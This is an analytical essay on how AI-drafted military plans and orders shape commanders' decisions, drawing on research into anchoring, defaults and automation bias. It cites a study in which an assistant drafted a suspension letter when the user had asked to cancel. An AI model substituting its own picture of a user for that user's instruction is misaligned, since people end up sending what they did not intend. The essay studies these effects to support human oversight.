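# How AI-Drafted Courses of Action and Orders Anchor the Commanders Who Approve Them

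## What does a commander approve when software drafts the plan?

A military headquarters turns a mission into an operation order, which the commander uses to direct subordinate units. The commander is responsible for the order but seldom writes it. A staff of officers and sergeants gathers information, develops courses of action (possible ways to carry out the mission, each detailed enough to compare with the others), recommends one, and writes the order based on the one the commander picks. Armed forces have begun to use software, mostly large language models, for parts of this work. An AI draft is a course of action, a comparison or an order that software writes first and a human then approves. The programs that write these drafts are a type of decision-support system, which gives a human decision maker information, options or a recommendation.

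When software drafts the plan, the commander still formally makes the decision. But people who start from a finished proposal tend to end up near it, and almost nobody has measured how strong this effect is for military orders.

### Seven steps from mission to order

The U.S. Army's military decision-making process has seven steps: receipt of mission, mission analysis, course of action (COA) development, COA analysis, COA comparison, COA approval and orders production. The sequence is much older than the software, and the same seven names appear in an earlier Army manual, *Staff Organization and Operations*. The Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020) describes the early steps in detail, including who proposes what.

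Receipt of mission is mostly administrative. The operations section alerts the staff, each section updates its running estimate (its standing record of facts and assumptions in its own field), and the executive officer, who runs the staff, draws up a timeline. The commander decides how much time the headquarters may take and whether to shorten the process, then issues brief initial guidance. As a rule, subordinate units get at least two thirds of the available time, so a brigade that receives its mission at noon and must attack 42 hours later has 14 hours to produce an order. That puts the deadline at 0200, and an 0200 briefing is the guide's example of a timeline that probably needs adjusting.

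During mission analysis, the staff drafts much of what everyone later takes as given. Staff officers propose a problem statement, a mission statement and a list of the information the commander will need to make decisions. The executive officer or lead planner proposes the criteria for judging the courses of action, with weights if needed. The staff briefs all of this to the commander, who approves or changes each item. The Army wants the criteria settled this early to remove a source of bias before anyone compares the options.

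Commanders at brigade level and below write their intent themselves. The intent states the purpose, key tasks and desired end state in three to five sentences, and subordinates fall back on it when the plan fails. At higher headquarters, where planners run several efforts at once, the staff may draft the intent for the commander to approve or edit. Commanders also give planning guidance at this stage, naming courses of action the staff should look at and ruling out any they will not accept.

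During COA development the staff compares the strength of the two sides, generates options, assigns forces to tasks and produces a sketch and a written statement for each option. It then checks that each course is feasible, acceptable, suitable, complete and distinguishable from the others. The commander hears a briefing and selects which courses go forward.

COA analysis usually means a war game. The officers who built the courses play them through in turns of action, reaction and counteraction, while the intelligence officer plays the enemy. Under the guide's rules, participants should not defend a course just because they developed it, and should not let their sense of what the commander wants influence the analysis. The staff records strengths and weaknesses and corrects the plans as it goes. Briefing the commander at this point is optional.

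The staff then compares the courses of action, usually in a matrix. It scores each course on each approved criterion and multiplies the score by that criterion's weight. The totals rank the courses, and the staff normally recommends the one with the best total. The guide's sample criteria are casualties, the hours the enemy needs to reach a certain line, and the number of changes to the force's organisation. Putting more weight on casualties and less on time can reverse the ranking, so whoever sets the weights has already made a fair part of the choice.

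At COA approval, the commander accepts the recommendation, modifies a course, picks another, or rejects them all and sends the staff back to work. In orders production, the staff expands the chosen course into a full order with annexes, and the executive officer checks the parts against one another. The commander then reads and approves the order before it goes out.

### The signature is old, the drafter is new

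Commanders have always signed what other people wrote, and machine-made numbers are not new to the process either. Staffs commonly settle a war-game turn with a force-ratio calculator, which estimates relative strength and casualties from each side's combat power. The U.S. Army expects leaders to adjust the result for factors such as morale. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Major Vincenzo Gallitelli of the Italian Army (2025) cites Robert McNamara's body counts in Vietnam to argue that commanders trust figures too readily and that AI systems could make this worse. His warning is fair, but much of it applies equally to a weighted matrix that a captain filled in by hand.

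In the ordinary process, the commander approves the mission statement and the criteria, excludes some options and chooses among others hours before the order appears, so the final signature rests on a series of smaller decisions. Software that goes from mission to finished course of action in seconds can skip those decisions unless the headquarters deliberately keeps them. Kuczynski (2023), in *Military Decision-Making Process*, an introduction to an Army lessons-learned handbook, says the process cannot work without the commander's involvement.

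Under the Army's existing process for emergencies, a commander with very little time can direct the staff to develop a single course of action. A small team puts it together, often from the commander's own intuition and experience, and the commander war-games it mentally before the staff refines it. The commander's judgement therefore shapes the plan before the staff fills in the detail. An AI draft reverses this order, so the commander has to fit that judgement into a detailed plan that already looks complete.

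An officer who spent six hours building a plan knows which assumption was shaky and which option the team dropped at the last minute. An essay in War on the Rocks this year argued that checking a polished recommendation at machine speed is a different mental task from building one from scratch, and that better models may make the checking harder because fluent reasoning can hide a weak assumption. A human drafter can also be fluent and wrong, but the commander can ask that officer where a number came from and hold the officer accountable for the answer.

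Corrections are also harder to carry through when a draft arrives complete. The Army advises staffs not to fill in the war game's planning matrix beforehand. Doing so saves time, but any later change to the plan means updating every related cell, and a missed cell compounds the error. A full AI draft creates the same problem on a much larger scale. If the commander corrects the fuel figure in one paragraph, somebody still has to find every movement table and annex that depended on it.

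### What the current tools hand over

As of autumn 2026 four American efforts matter most here, and they deliver rather different things.

COA-GPT comes closest to the planning process itself. The Army Research Laboratory took this experimental program to Project Convergence Capstone 6, a large Army experiment at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes a platform with which soldiers generate and compare options, giving instructions partly by drawing on a shared map. The human therefore receives the products of several planning steps at once. The laboratory claims that the program could cut planning from days or hours to seconds, but it published no results alongside the claim on the quality of the plans or on what officers did with them. It lists the effect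 on the staff's traditional responsibilities as a subject for future work.

Thunderforge is for much larger headquarters. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, gave Scale AI a prototype contract, with Anduril and Microsoft as partners. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that Indo-Pacific Command and European Command were to get the system first. According to the unit's statement in Defense One (2025), it is intended for campaign development, theatre-wide resource allocation and strategic assessment. The contract announcement, as quoted by MeriTalk, said that AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) would run war games and "refine proposed courses of action". Commanders at this level may already get their own intent in draft from the staff. These descriptions of Thunderforge's purpose come from the buyer and its contractors,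 and they date from before anyone had put the system to serious use.

Agent Network, which the Department of Defense (now styled the Department of War) launched in June 2026, produces options for action, chiefly for targeting. In the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, officials describe agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn the findings into "clearly presented options for commanders within seconds". The department says that the network does not select or strike targets on its own and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. The announcement does not mention drafted orders. Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) describes the aim as putting agents inside command systems such as Maven Smart System, the targeting and command software built on Palantir's technology.

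It is hard to tell how much of Agent Network commanders can use today. The department announced it in the present tense, but the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads the project, describes a phased approach on its *Organization* page, with the first targeting agents due within the first year. In its coverage of the launch, Defense One (2026) noted continuing concern about the power and governance of such agents. So far, the assurance that commanders stay in charge covers who gives approval but not how often they approve the first option shown.

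GenAI.mil is the least specialised of the four and has by far the most users. The department-wide site gives soldiers, civilians and contractors access to commercial language models, and CDAO counts one million unique users and nearly 40 million prompts, or about 40 per user. The department added a version of ChatGPT in August, according to War on the Rocks, for document-heavy work that includes planning and logistics. In March, Bloomberg Government's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026) reported that Google's Gemini agents would arrive as well, first on unclassified networks, to automate routine jobs. These models can draft anything from a mission statement or a paragraph of an order to a routine e-mail, and CDAO gives only one total for all these uses.

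According to the official descriptions, none of the purpose-built tools produces a complete operation order. The general models on GenAI.mil could write one, but the office has certified the site for controlled unclassified information, and orders for real operations are usually classified. A brigade commander reviewing a complete AI-drafted order would therefore be slightly ahead of what the department has announced, though a staff could assemble such an order today from options made in one program and paragraphs made in another.

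### One order at 0200

Suppose a brigade commander has a plan drafted by software. The draft sets a limit of advance, the line beyond which her units may not go, 60 kilometres forward. It is based on the brigade having 200,000 gallons of fuel, enough for 24 hours of manoeuvre, but that figure is a day old. The brigade now has 150,000 gallons, which at the same rate will last 18 hours and carry it about 45 kilometres. Researchers have separate names for the several things that can now go wrong.

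Anchoring means settling on a judgement too close to the first value or plan one sees. Suppose a commander learns of a fuel constraint and pulls back the line in the software's draft, but only to 55 kilometres. With a blank map, she would have drawn it at 45.

The default effect is people's tendency to choose an option more often when it will take effect unless they change it. If the commander does nothing, the order goes to the battalions at 0400. The 60-kilometre line stays where it is because moving it means waking three people and redoing an annex.

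Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, and it produces two kinds of error. In a commission error, the human follows wrong machine advice. For example, a commander accepts the draft's figure even though the logistics officer's report of 150,000 gallons contradicts it. In an omission error, the human misses something because the machine did not flag it. For example, the software gives no warning that a bridge on the route cannot carry tanks, and the commander does not check because the software usually catches such things. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that language models may worsen the problem, since they can present false information confidently and make users more willing to accept a bad recommendation.

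Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure, rejecting machine advice that would have improved the decision. Say the draft is right this time and includes a request for another 400,000 gallons. The commander deletes the request because last week's draft was nonsense, and her brigade stops short of its objective. *Automating the Action Officer* (Canter, 2026), an essay by an officer who has done staff work at the Pentagon and the White House, lists both distrust of valid machine output and surrender to automation bias under stress as risks.

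A staff officer's draft could also anchor a commander, whereas automation bias and algorithm aversion depend on her knowing, or believing, that a machine wrote it. These effects can be very hard to tell apart from the outside. If she signs an order unchanged and its fuel figure is correct, the signed order doesn't show whether she checked it carefully or stopped reading after the first page. To find out how the draft affected her decision, one would need to know what she would have ordered without it.

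## Why does a draft pull the decision towards itself?

Researchers can't observe a brigade commander making the same decision both with and without the software's draft, but psychologists can run a similar comparison on smaller decisions. They show one group a number, a preselected option or a machine's answer, show another group something different, and compare what the groups decide. This research supports three explanations of how a drafted order could shape the final order: anchoring, default effects and automation bias. A fourth explanation, that the draft determines which options the commander sees at all, so far rests more on argument than on experiment.

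### The first number on the page

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, described the experiment that made anchoring famous. They spun a wheel of fortune, asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number that came up, and then asked for an exact estimate. Although the number was irrelevant to the question, the median estimate was 25 per cent among people who started from 10 and 45 per cent among those who started from 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

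They proposed that people start from the number and adjust away from it, but stop too soon. The starting point can even be a person's own unfinished calculation. Two groups of high-school students had five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8×7×6×5×4×3×2×1, and its median estimate was 2,250. The other saw the same numbers in ascending order, and its median estimate was 512. Multiplying the first few numbers from the left gives a much larger result in descending order than in ascending order. Both medians were far below the correct answer of 40,320.

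Anchoring also affects how likely people think a plan is to succeed. In an experiment that Tversky and Kahneman report, people could bet on drawing a red marble once from a bag that was half red, or on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90 per cent red, putting the marble back each time. Most preferred the second bet, although its chance of winning is only about 48 per cent (0.9 to the seventh power). An operation order often depends on a similar series of steps. If seven things must go right, such as the bridge holding and the fuel arriving, and each has an independent 90 per cent chance, the plan is slightly more likely to fail than to succeed. A commander who finds each step likely will tend to overestimate the whole plan's chance of success, whether an AI or a staff officer drafted it.

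Later research has mostly confirmed the basic effect, though researchers disagree about much else. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies), combined 2,601 results and found an average effect of about 0.8 standard deviations, large by the standards of psychology. The effect stayed large after a correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results and leave out null ones. It shrank or disappeared when the anchor was a random number or an incidental one, meaning a number that happened to be nearby. Replication Index, a research blog, cites a large replication of incidental anchoring that found an effect of 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero. A drafted limit of advance differs from both kinds of anchor because it is a proposed answer to the exact question the commander has to settle.

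The conditions that strengthen or weaken anchoring matter for a headquarters, but the sources disagree about some of them. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* tested many conditions in one preregistered experiment (the analysis plan was published in advance) with 1,968 people. Mental load and more extreme anchors increased anchoring, while people who felt they knew the subject showed less of it. Incentives made little difference, although *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* links them to smaller effects. Putting the anchor and the estimate on separate pages also made little difference, so a draft may still anchor a commander who glances at it, closes it and then tries to think for herself.

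Tversky and Kahneman's explanation of anchoring is also in some doubt. If people adjust away from an anchor until they run out of time or effort, then those with less time should end up closer to it. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues tested this prediction in four studies with 898 people and did not find the effect. They would discard the model in its current form, though they still expect some other adjustment model to work. But the metastudy's results fit anchoring and adjustment better than the main rival theory, in which an anchor brings to mind facts that agree with it. It is therefore safer to rely on the effect than on any one explanation of it.

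Most of this work uses numbers, but much of an order is text about who goes where. Two recent studies come closer to that. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reported that crowdworkers labelling ambiguous material anchored on a language model's suggestions. The researchers noted that such workers may be unusually easy to influence and that specialists might behave differently. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), people answered a question, read an AI analysis and answered again. Their overall accuracy rose from 45.7 to 57.5 per cent, but some of their written reasons looked like anchoring, because they changed their answer after fixing on one cue that the analysis had made prominent.

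That improvement raises a fair objection to calling the pull a bias. Unlike a wheel of fortune, which contains no information about Africa, a fuel calculation contains information about fuel, so a sensible person should move towards it. The metastudy found that less informative anchors had less effect, which suggests that people do take some account of how informative an anchor is. The mistake is to stay close to the draft's figure after learning that its data are out of date.

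Anchoring predicts that commanders will correct a drafted order in the right direction but not far enough. Their corrections should fall shortest in the fields they know least. A former logistics officer, for example, would probably fix the fuel figure properly but leave the air-defence coverage too close to the draft. Evidence from lawyers and judges on whether expertise protects against anchoring is thin. Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues pooled studies of numeric anchors in legal decisions and found hints that legal expertise matters, but also signs of publication bias.

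### An order that goes out unless someone stops it

Anchoring changes what a person judges to be right. A default can affect the outcome without changing her judgement, because the preselected option takes effect if she does nothing.

Researchers usually give three reasons why defaults work: people may read a default as a recommendation from someone who knows better (endorsement), changing it may take effort (ease), and people may treat it as something they already have, so that changing it feels like a loss (endowment). *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 studies and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, though effects varied widely and the default backfired in two studies. Defaults worked better when they operated through endorsement or endowment.

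A drafted order can influence a commander through implied endorsement, the effort of changing it, and the reference point it sets. Because it comes from a staff whose job is to make recommendations, it seems endorsed even if no officer has examined it. Most of the effort is in redoing the annexes after a change. The reference point is harder to notice. If the draft gives the main attack two artillery batteries, moving one to protect a flank looks like taking a battery away from the attack. Without the draft, it would just be a choice about where to put the battery.

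Researchers dispute the size of the effect. Defaults are a kind of nudge, an intervention that changes how a choice is presented without forbidding any option or changing its price much. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, put the average effect of nudges at 0.43 standard deviations and found that changes to the structure of a choice, including defaults, worked better than information alone. In the same year, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues reanalysed the data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* and cut the average to 0.04, though the results varied so much that some nudges may well work. Defaults are among the better candidates, but 0.68 is probably too high an estimate of their effect, and none of these figures transfers directly to a commander approving a drafted order at night.

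A newer experiment, *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026), comes closer to the case of a document that takes effect when a person sends it. It studied AI assistants that build up a picture of a user from earlier conversations and then receive an instruction that does not fit it. In one condition, the user asked to cancel, but the assistant drafted a letter that only suspended. Three quarters of participants sent it, and 11 of them still reported that they wanted to cancel. The others may have come round to suspending, so these 11 are the clearest cases of a draft taking effect against the sender's intention. When the assistant openly resisted the instruction, fewer people completed the task, but the letters they sent matched what they had asked for.

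The same thing could happen with software that has learned a commander's habits from her previous orders. She asks for a hasty attack, and the draft contains a pause like those she has always ordered. She would notice a warning that she normally pauses, but a pause in paragraph 3 of a long order is easier to miss.

Advice without a document can have much less effect. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to an AI chatbot or another person, or after getting no advice. They rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, and it gave them more facts and reasons, but donations did not differ between the groups. People may have firm views about giving money away, which would make them hard to influence by any means. But the participants also had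 to make the decision themselves, whereas Yang's participants had a finished letter in front of them.

Editing tools also make it easier to accept a draft. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) notes that most commercial AI writing tools let users accept a whole batch of suggestions at once by default. In *The Triage Trap*, a War on the Rocks essay about AI and command, Talbert (2026) likewise argues that operators using targeting screens will mostly approve targets if questioning one takes five clicks and approving it takes one.

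An anchored commander changes a detail in the draft only part of the way towards what she would have chosen without it, while a commander who accepts a default leaves the detail unchanged. Default effects should be strongest where a change would take the most work, even if the detail is doubtful. A limit of advance that six annexes depend on should therefore go unchanged more often than a reporting time that none depend on.

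### Automation bias and the Wharton experiments

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had students carry out a simulated flight task. Some had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. Others had only the instruments. Students with the computer missed events when it gave no alert, and they followed its recommendations even when these contradicted their training and instruments that were always right. The students without the computer did better on the monitoring task.

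Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed research on automation bias in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They attributed much of it to divided attention, because people with several jobs to do give less attention to the one the machine seems to have covered. They found the bias in novices and experts, and in teams as well as individuals, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it. An experienced commander, or several officers reading the same draft, may therefore not protect a headquarters from it.

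For the brigade's order, this predicts that the stale fuel figure will survive and that nobody will check the weak bridge. Reading the draft more carefully would not reveal the bridge, because the draft does not mention it.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), by two researchers at the Wharton School, reports the most detailed recent test with a language model. Participants were given seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants with AI access could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o as often as they liked and could type any answer they wanted. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, at random, with a short explanation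 either way.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked without AI and got 45.8 per cent of the puzzles right. Another 238 had access to AI, and they got 71.0 per cent right when it was set to be correct and 31.5 per cent when it was set to be wrong. They opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed correct advice 92.7 per cent of the time and wrong advice 79.8 per cent of the time. People with access were also about 12 points more confident on a 100-point scale, and their confidence did not fall reliably as they met more wrong answers.

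In the second experiment, some participants had a 30-second limit for each puzzle. In the third, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right.

| Experiment and condition | Participants | Correct without AI | Wrong AI answers followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, no time limit or pay | 359 | 45.8% | 79.8% |
| 2, no time limit | 257 | 46.9% | 74.6% |
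| 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 228 | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| 3, no pay or feedback | 212 | 42.4% | 80.0% |
| 3, pay and feedback | 238 | 64.2% | 57.7% |

The last column covers only puzzles on which the participant had consulted the AI. Pay and feedback together more than doubled the rate at which people rejected wrong answers, from 20.0 to 42.3 per cent, but this design can't show which of the two caused the increase. Even so, the paid group got only 45.5 per cent of puzzles right when the AI was set to be wrong, against 64.2 per cent without AI.

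Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender" and regard it as broader than automation bias, because the person stops reasoning altogether. They may be right that people stop reasoning, but the experiments count cases where people adopt a wrong machine answer, which is already called a commission error.

The figure from this work that has spread furthest in the military debate needs some care. In *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, a student newspaper column on AI in targeting, Gupta (2026) wrote that the 30-second limit roughly tripled the odds of giving in to a wrong AI answer. The paper reports an odds ratio of 3.19 from a model that pooled all three experiments, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.03 to 9.88, so the true increase could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly tenfold. In the experiment that tested time pressure directly,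 people followed wrong answers about as often with the limit as without it.

Time pressure changed the outcome for people who did not follow the wrong answer. Across the experiments, the share of cases in which someone rejected it and found the right one fell by about 12 points under time pressure, to 6.2 per cent. The share in which someone rejected it and still failed rose by about 8 points, to 13.8 per cent. (In the timed experiment, running out of time counted as failing.) A commander with ten minutes may therefore see that the drafted line is wrong but not have time to work out where it should be. Telling her to be more sceptical would not solve this problem, because it comes from a lack of time rather than blind trust.

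Several features of the experiments limit how far their results apply to officers. The puzzles take about a minute and have one correct answer, whereas most decisions in an order take longer and have no single correct answer. The experimenters set the AI to be wrong about half the time. Participants also chose whether to open the chat, and those who did may have been the ones who were stuck. In the second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants used the AI once or never, and their accuracy did not depend on whether it was right. A commander whose staff works from AI drafts cannot avoid the AI in this way, because the staff brings her the draft.

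### Options the commander never sees

In the cases so far, the commander could find everything she needed to disagree with the draft. Talbert, a U.S. Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports Special Operations Command, describes a case in which she can't. In what he calls the triage trap, software filters the options before the commander weighs any of them. This differs from automation bias, in which she sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the recommended one, because she now sees only one target and is left to approve it.

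Talbert separates the two because they need different remedies. Teaching people to doubt a recommendation does not help them notice an option that is missing from the screen. His essay contains no measurements and relies on reported cases and one from his own experience, a training exercise in which he played on the enemy side. An AI system watching hotel cameras lost track of a man who left by a side exit with his head down and a simple disguise. The system gave that camera's feed a low priority and promoted others in which it had more confident matches. Nobody had reason to look at the feed until another sensor suggested the man had left. An analyst then rewound the footage and recognised his uneven walk.

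A planning staff can fall into a less obvious version of the trap when it compares courses of action in a matrix. Suppose the software drafts three courses and ranks them from 1 (best) to 3 on each of three criteria. As in the Army's matrix, the course with the lowest weighted total wins.

| Course | Speed | Protection | Simplicity | Total with weights 2, 1, 1 | Total with weights 1, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
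| A | 1 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 9 |

A wins with 7 if the draft doubles the weight on speed, and B wins with 6 if it doubles the weight on protection. The choice between A and B therefore depends on the weights, and a commander who checks all nine ranks against the map and finds them correct has still not checked that choice.

The choice between A and B depends on the weights given to speed (s), protection (p) and simplicity (m). A scores s + 3p + 2m and B scores 3s + p + m, and the lower score wins, so A beats B only when 2s is greater than 2p + m. If the other two weights are 1, speed must have a weight above 1.5 for A to win. At equal weights, B wins by 5 to 6. Course C cannot win with any positive weights, so the commander has a real choice between only two of the three courses on the slide. C would need p to be greater than s + m to beat A, and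 s to be greater than p + 2m to beat B, and both cannot be true.

Ranks also don't show how far apart the options are. A could be first on speed by ten minutes or ten hours, and the matrix would look the same.

Whether this counts as a triage trap depends on the display. If the software prints the weights above the columns and the commander doesn't question them, she is making an ordinary error of over-reliance. If it shows her only ranks and a recommendation, the weights have already determined the result without her seeing them. A fourth course that the software generated and dropped is even harder to recover, because she can't bring it back by recalculating the scores on the slide. The Army has commanders approve the weights before any courses exist, so that they can't choose weights to favour one. A tool that produces courses, weights and totals together removes that protection, unless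 the commander fixes the weights first and the staff enters them.

Admitting that nobody knows yet is one option that tends to drop out of consideration. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice is wrong and when accuracy is rewarded. In a headquarters, "I don't know" would mean holding the order and sending out a reconnaissance patrol, which looks like a step backwards next to a draft with three complete courses of action. No one seems to have tested this with commanders. A direct test would remove a strong course from the draft and count how many commanders put it back.

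Human staffs also filter options, and they can drop a course of action before anyone draws it up because they know what the commander prefers. Talbert accepts that this institutional pressure is old. With a human staff, though, the captain who dropped a course remembers which one it was.

### What makes the pull stronger

The evidence that time pressure strengthens a draft's pull is mixed. Under a deadline, the Wharton participants were no more likely to accept the answer they were given, but they were worse at replacing it when they rejected it. Röseler and colleagues found no stronger anchoring when people had less time. A short deadline probably does harm by keeping the commander from developing an alternative. It also makes any change harder, which strengthens the draft as the default.

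Workload is a better-supported explanation. Mental load increased anchoring in the metastudy, and Parasuraman and Manzey tied complacency to having several tasks at once. In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, a research review focused on health care, Lyell and Coiera (2017) argued that people can over-rely on a machine even when they have only one task, if its answer is hard to verify. A drafted order is hard to verify because checking one movement time means knowing the road, the vehicles, the other units on the road and when the bridge opens. An officer who checks all of this has redone the staff work that the software was supposed to save.

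A good record makes people check less. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced "complacency"*, found that people caught fewer failures of an automated system when its reliability was constant than when it varied. Checking less is partly reasonable. Suppose a full check of a draft takes an hour and one draft in 50 contains a serious error. The staff spends an average of 50 hours checking for each error it finds. If the software improves to one error in 500 drafts, that rises to 500 hours, and any sensible executive officer will start to ask whether the checks are worth the time, even though each remaining error is as dangerous as before.

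The drafts' record may also look better than their quality justifies. The paid participants at Wharton learned within seconds whether each answer was right, but a headquarters seldom learns whether an order was right. If the attack succeeds, nobody finds out that a different axis would have caused half as many casualties, and if the enemy never turns up, a bad plan looks like a good one. The commander's trust grows with each uneventful order, even though nothing has tested the draft.

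Accountability can reduce this pull, at least in the laboratory. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, told some participants that they would have to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. These participants made fewer omission and commission errors than those who answered for something else or for nothing. The commander is already responsible for everything in the order, but the staff officer who asked for the draft and the executive officer who checked that its parts agree might catch an error sooner, and each can assume that someone else, or the software, has checked the substance. Talbert lists "The AI already checked that" among the most dangerous phrases in an operations centre. He adds that evaluation criteria and career risk shape behaviour as strongly as software design does. An officer whose evaluation rewards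 speed has little reason to spend an hour questioning a draft that is usually right.

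## How can the influence of a draft be measured?

A headquarters that wants to know how much software shapes its orders will probably start with the acceptance rate, the share of drafts that the reviewer approves without change. The rate is easy to calculate, but on its own it shows very little about the software's influence.

Suppose software drafts 100 orders, and 10 contain one serious error each. Reviewer A changes 10 drafts, 8 flawed and 2 sound, and fixes the 8 errors. Reviewer B also changes 10 drafts, all of them sound.

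| Reviewer | Acceptance rate | Error-catch rate | Sound drafts changed | Flawed orders issued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80% | 2 of 90 | 2 |
| B | 90% | 0% | 10 of 90 | 10 |
| A perfect reviewer | 90% | 100% | 0 of 90 | 0 |

The acceptance rate also depends on what counts as a change. If any edit counts, a commander who corrects a comma in every order has a rate of zero, even if she approved every decision in them. Her rate may also be 100 per cent when her staff heavily revised the software's draft before she saw it.

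### Errors planted on purpose

The error-catch rate is the share of a draft's errors that a reviewer finds and corrects. Calculating it requires knowing every error in the draft. Nobody has such a list for real orders, because mistakes that cause no trouble usually go unnoticed, so researchers plant the errors themselves.

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, gave 20 professionals a flawed analysis plan to improve and a flawed piece of finished work to evaluate. A researcher marked which of the planted flaws each person caught. Because the participants had no AI help on either task, their scores reflected their own ability to judge the work. An experiment on drafted orders would also need a list of planted flaws, but its reviewers would work under their normal conditions.

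The measured catch rate will be too high if the planted errors are cruder than the software's real mistakes, or if every draft contains one, since people check more closely when they expect failures. Small samples also make the rate imprecise. Reviewer A caught 8 errors out of 10, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 44 to 97 per cent. Researchers should also count errors found and errors fixed separately, because some of Shaw and Nave's participants rejected a wrong answer and still failed to find the right one.

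A high error-catch rate is easy to achieve by changing everything, so it needs the rate of needless changes beside it. Signal detection theory combines the two. It separates how well a person can tell flawed drafts from sound ones (sensitivity, or d′) from how much evidence she wants before she acts (the criterion, or c). With H as the share of flawed drafts she changes and F as the share of sound drafts she changes, the formulas are:

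d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0, 80 per cent becomes 0.84 and 20 per cent becomes −0.84. A commander who changes 80 per cent of flawed drafts and 20 per cent of sound ones in the afternoon has a d′ of 1.68 and a c of 0. If she changes 50 per cent of flawed drafts and 4.6 per cent of sound ones at night, her d′ is still 1.68, but her c rises to 0.84. She is just as good at telling flawed drafts from sound ones, but needs more convincing before she changes one.

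Overall accuracy would hide this. If 10 drafts in 100 are flawed, she handles 80 correctly in the afternoon and about 91 at night, because she leaves more of the sound ones alone. But she also lets through 5 flawed drafts at night, up from 2 in the afternoon.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a shift of this kind in 290 people who judged whether a set of words shared a theme. Those who received an AI recommendation needed less evidence to say yes than a control group without AI, although overall accuracy did not differ. The shift would have been very hard to see without the control group.

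### Counting what survives

The survival share is the proportion of a draft's elements that remain in the approved version. It is more informative than the acceptance rate because it distinguishes correcting a comma from replacing the plan. However, it depends heavily on what the researcher treats as an element and when an element counts as removed.

Software engineers have the same difficulty with lines of code. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (Gurov, 2026) tracked 32.5 million lines across 120 projects. The median life of a line fell from 3.0 years to 1.3 when moved and rewritten lines were counted as deleted. Anyone measuring how much of a draft order survives must likewise decide how to count a task that a staff officer moves to another paragraph or rewords without changing who does what.

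For a plan, it makes more sense to count surviving commitments than surviving words. *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this for travel itineraries. An item, such as the flight on a given route or the hotel in a given city, survived if it kept the same value. The equivalent items in an order would be which battalion takes which objective, by when, and with which artillery in support.

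Counting the words that survive from a draft can overstate or understate its influence. The count can be too high because an order has fixed headings and stock phrases that would be there whoever wrote it. *Structure for Reading, Prose for Writing* (2026) compared a completed business form with the blank one and found that they shared 26 per cent of their ten-word sequences. Suppose 300 words of a 1,000-word draft are boilerplate and the reviewer rewrites half of the other 700. A simple count shows that 65 per cent of the draft survived, but only 50 per cent of what the software contributed did.

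A word count can also show a draft as almost intact when an editor has removed its decision. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) reports that when analysts in a cyber-security centre edited AI drafts of their reports, their most common edit removed only the recommended action and left the analysis unchanged.

The measured influence of a draft also depends on whether the shared text is counted as a share of the draft or of the final document. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026) separates retention, the share of draft sentences with a counterpart in the final text, from intervention, the share of final sentences with no counterpart in the draft. If 85 of a draft's 100 sentences survive in a final order of 340 sentences, retention is 85 per cent and intervention is 75 per cent, because people wrote the other 255 sentences.

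Researchers must also decide when to measure how much of a draft survives. In *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* (2026), programmers later discarded most of the code suggestions they had accepted. A headquarters that measures survival at signature will miss corrections it makes in follow-up orders.

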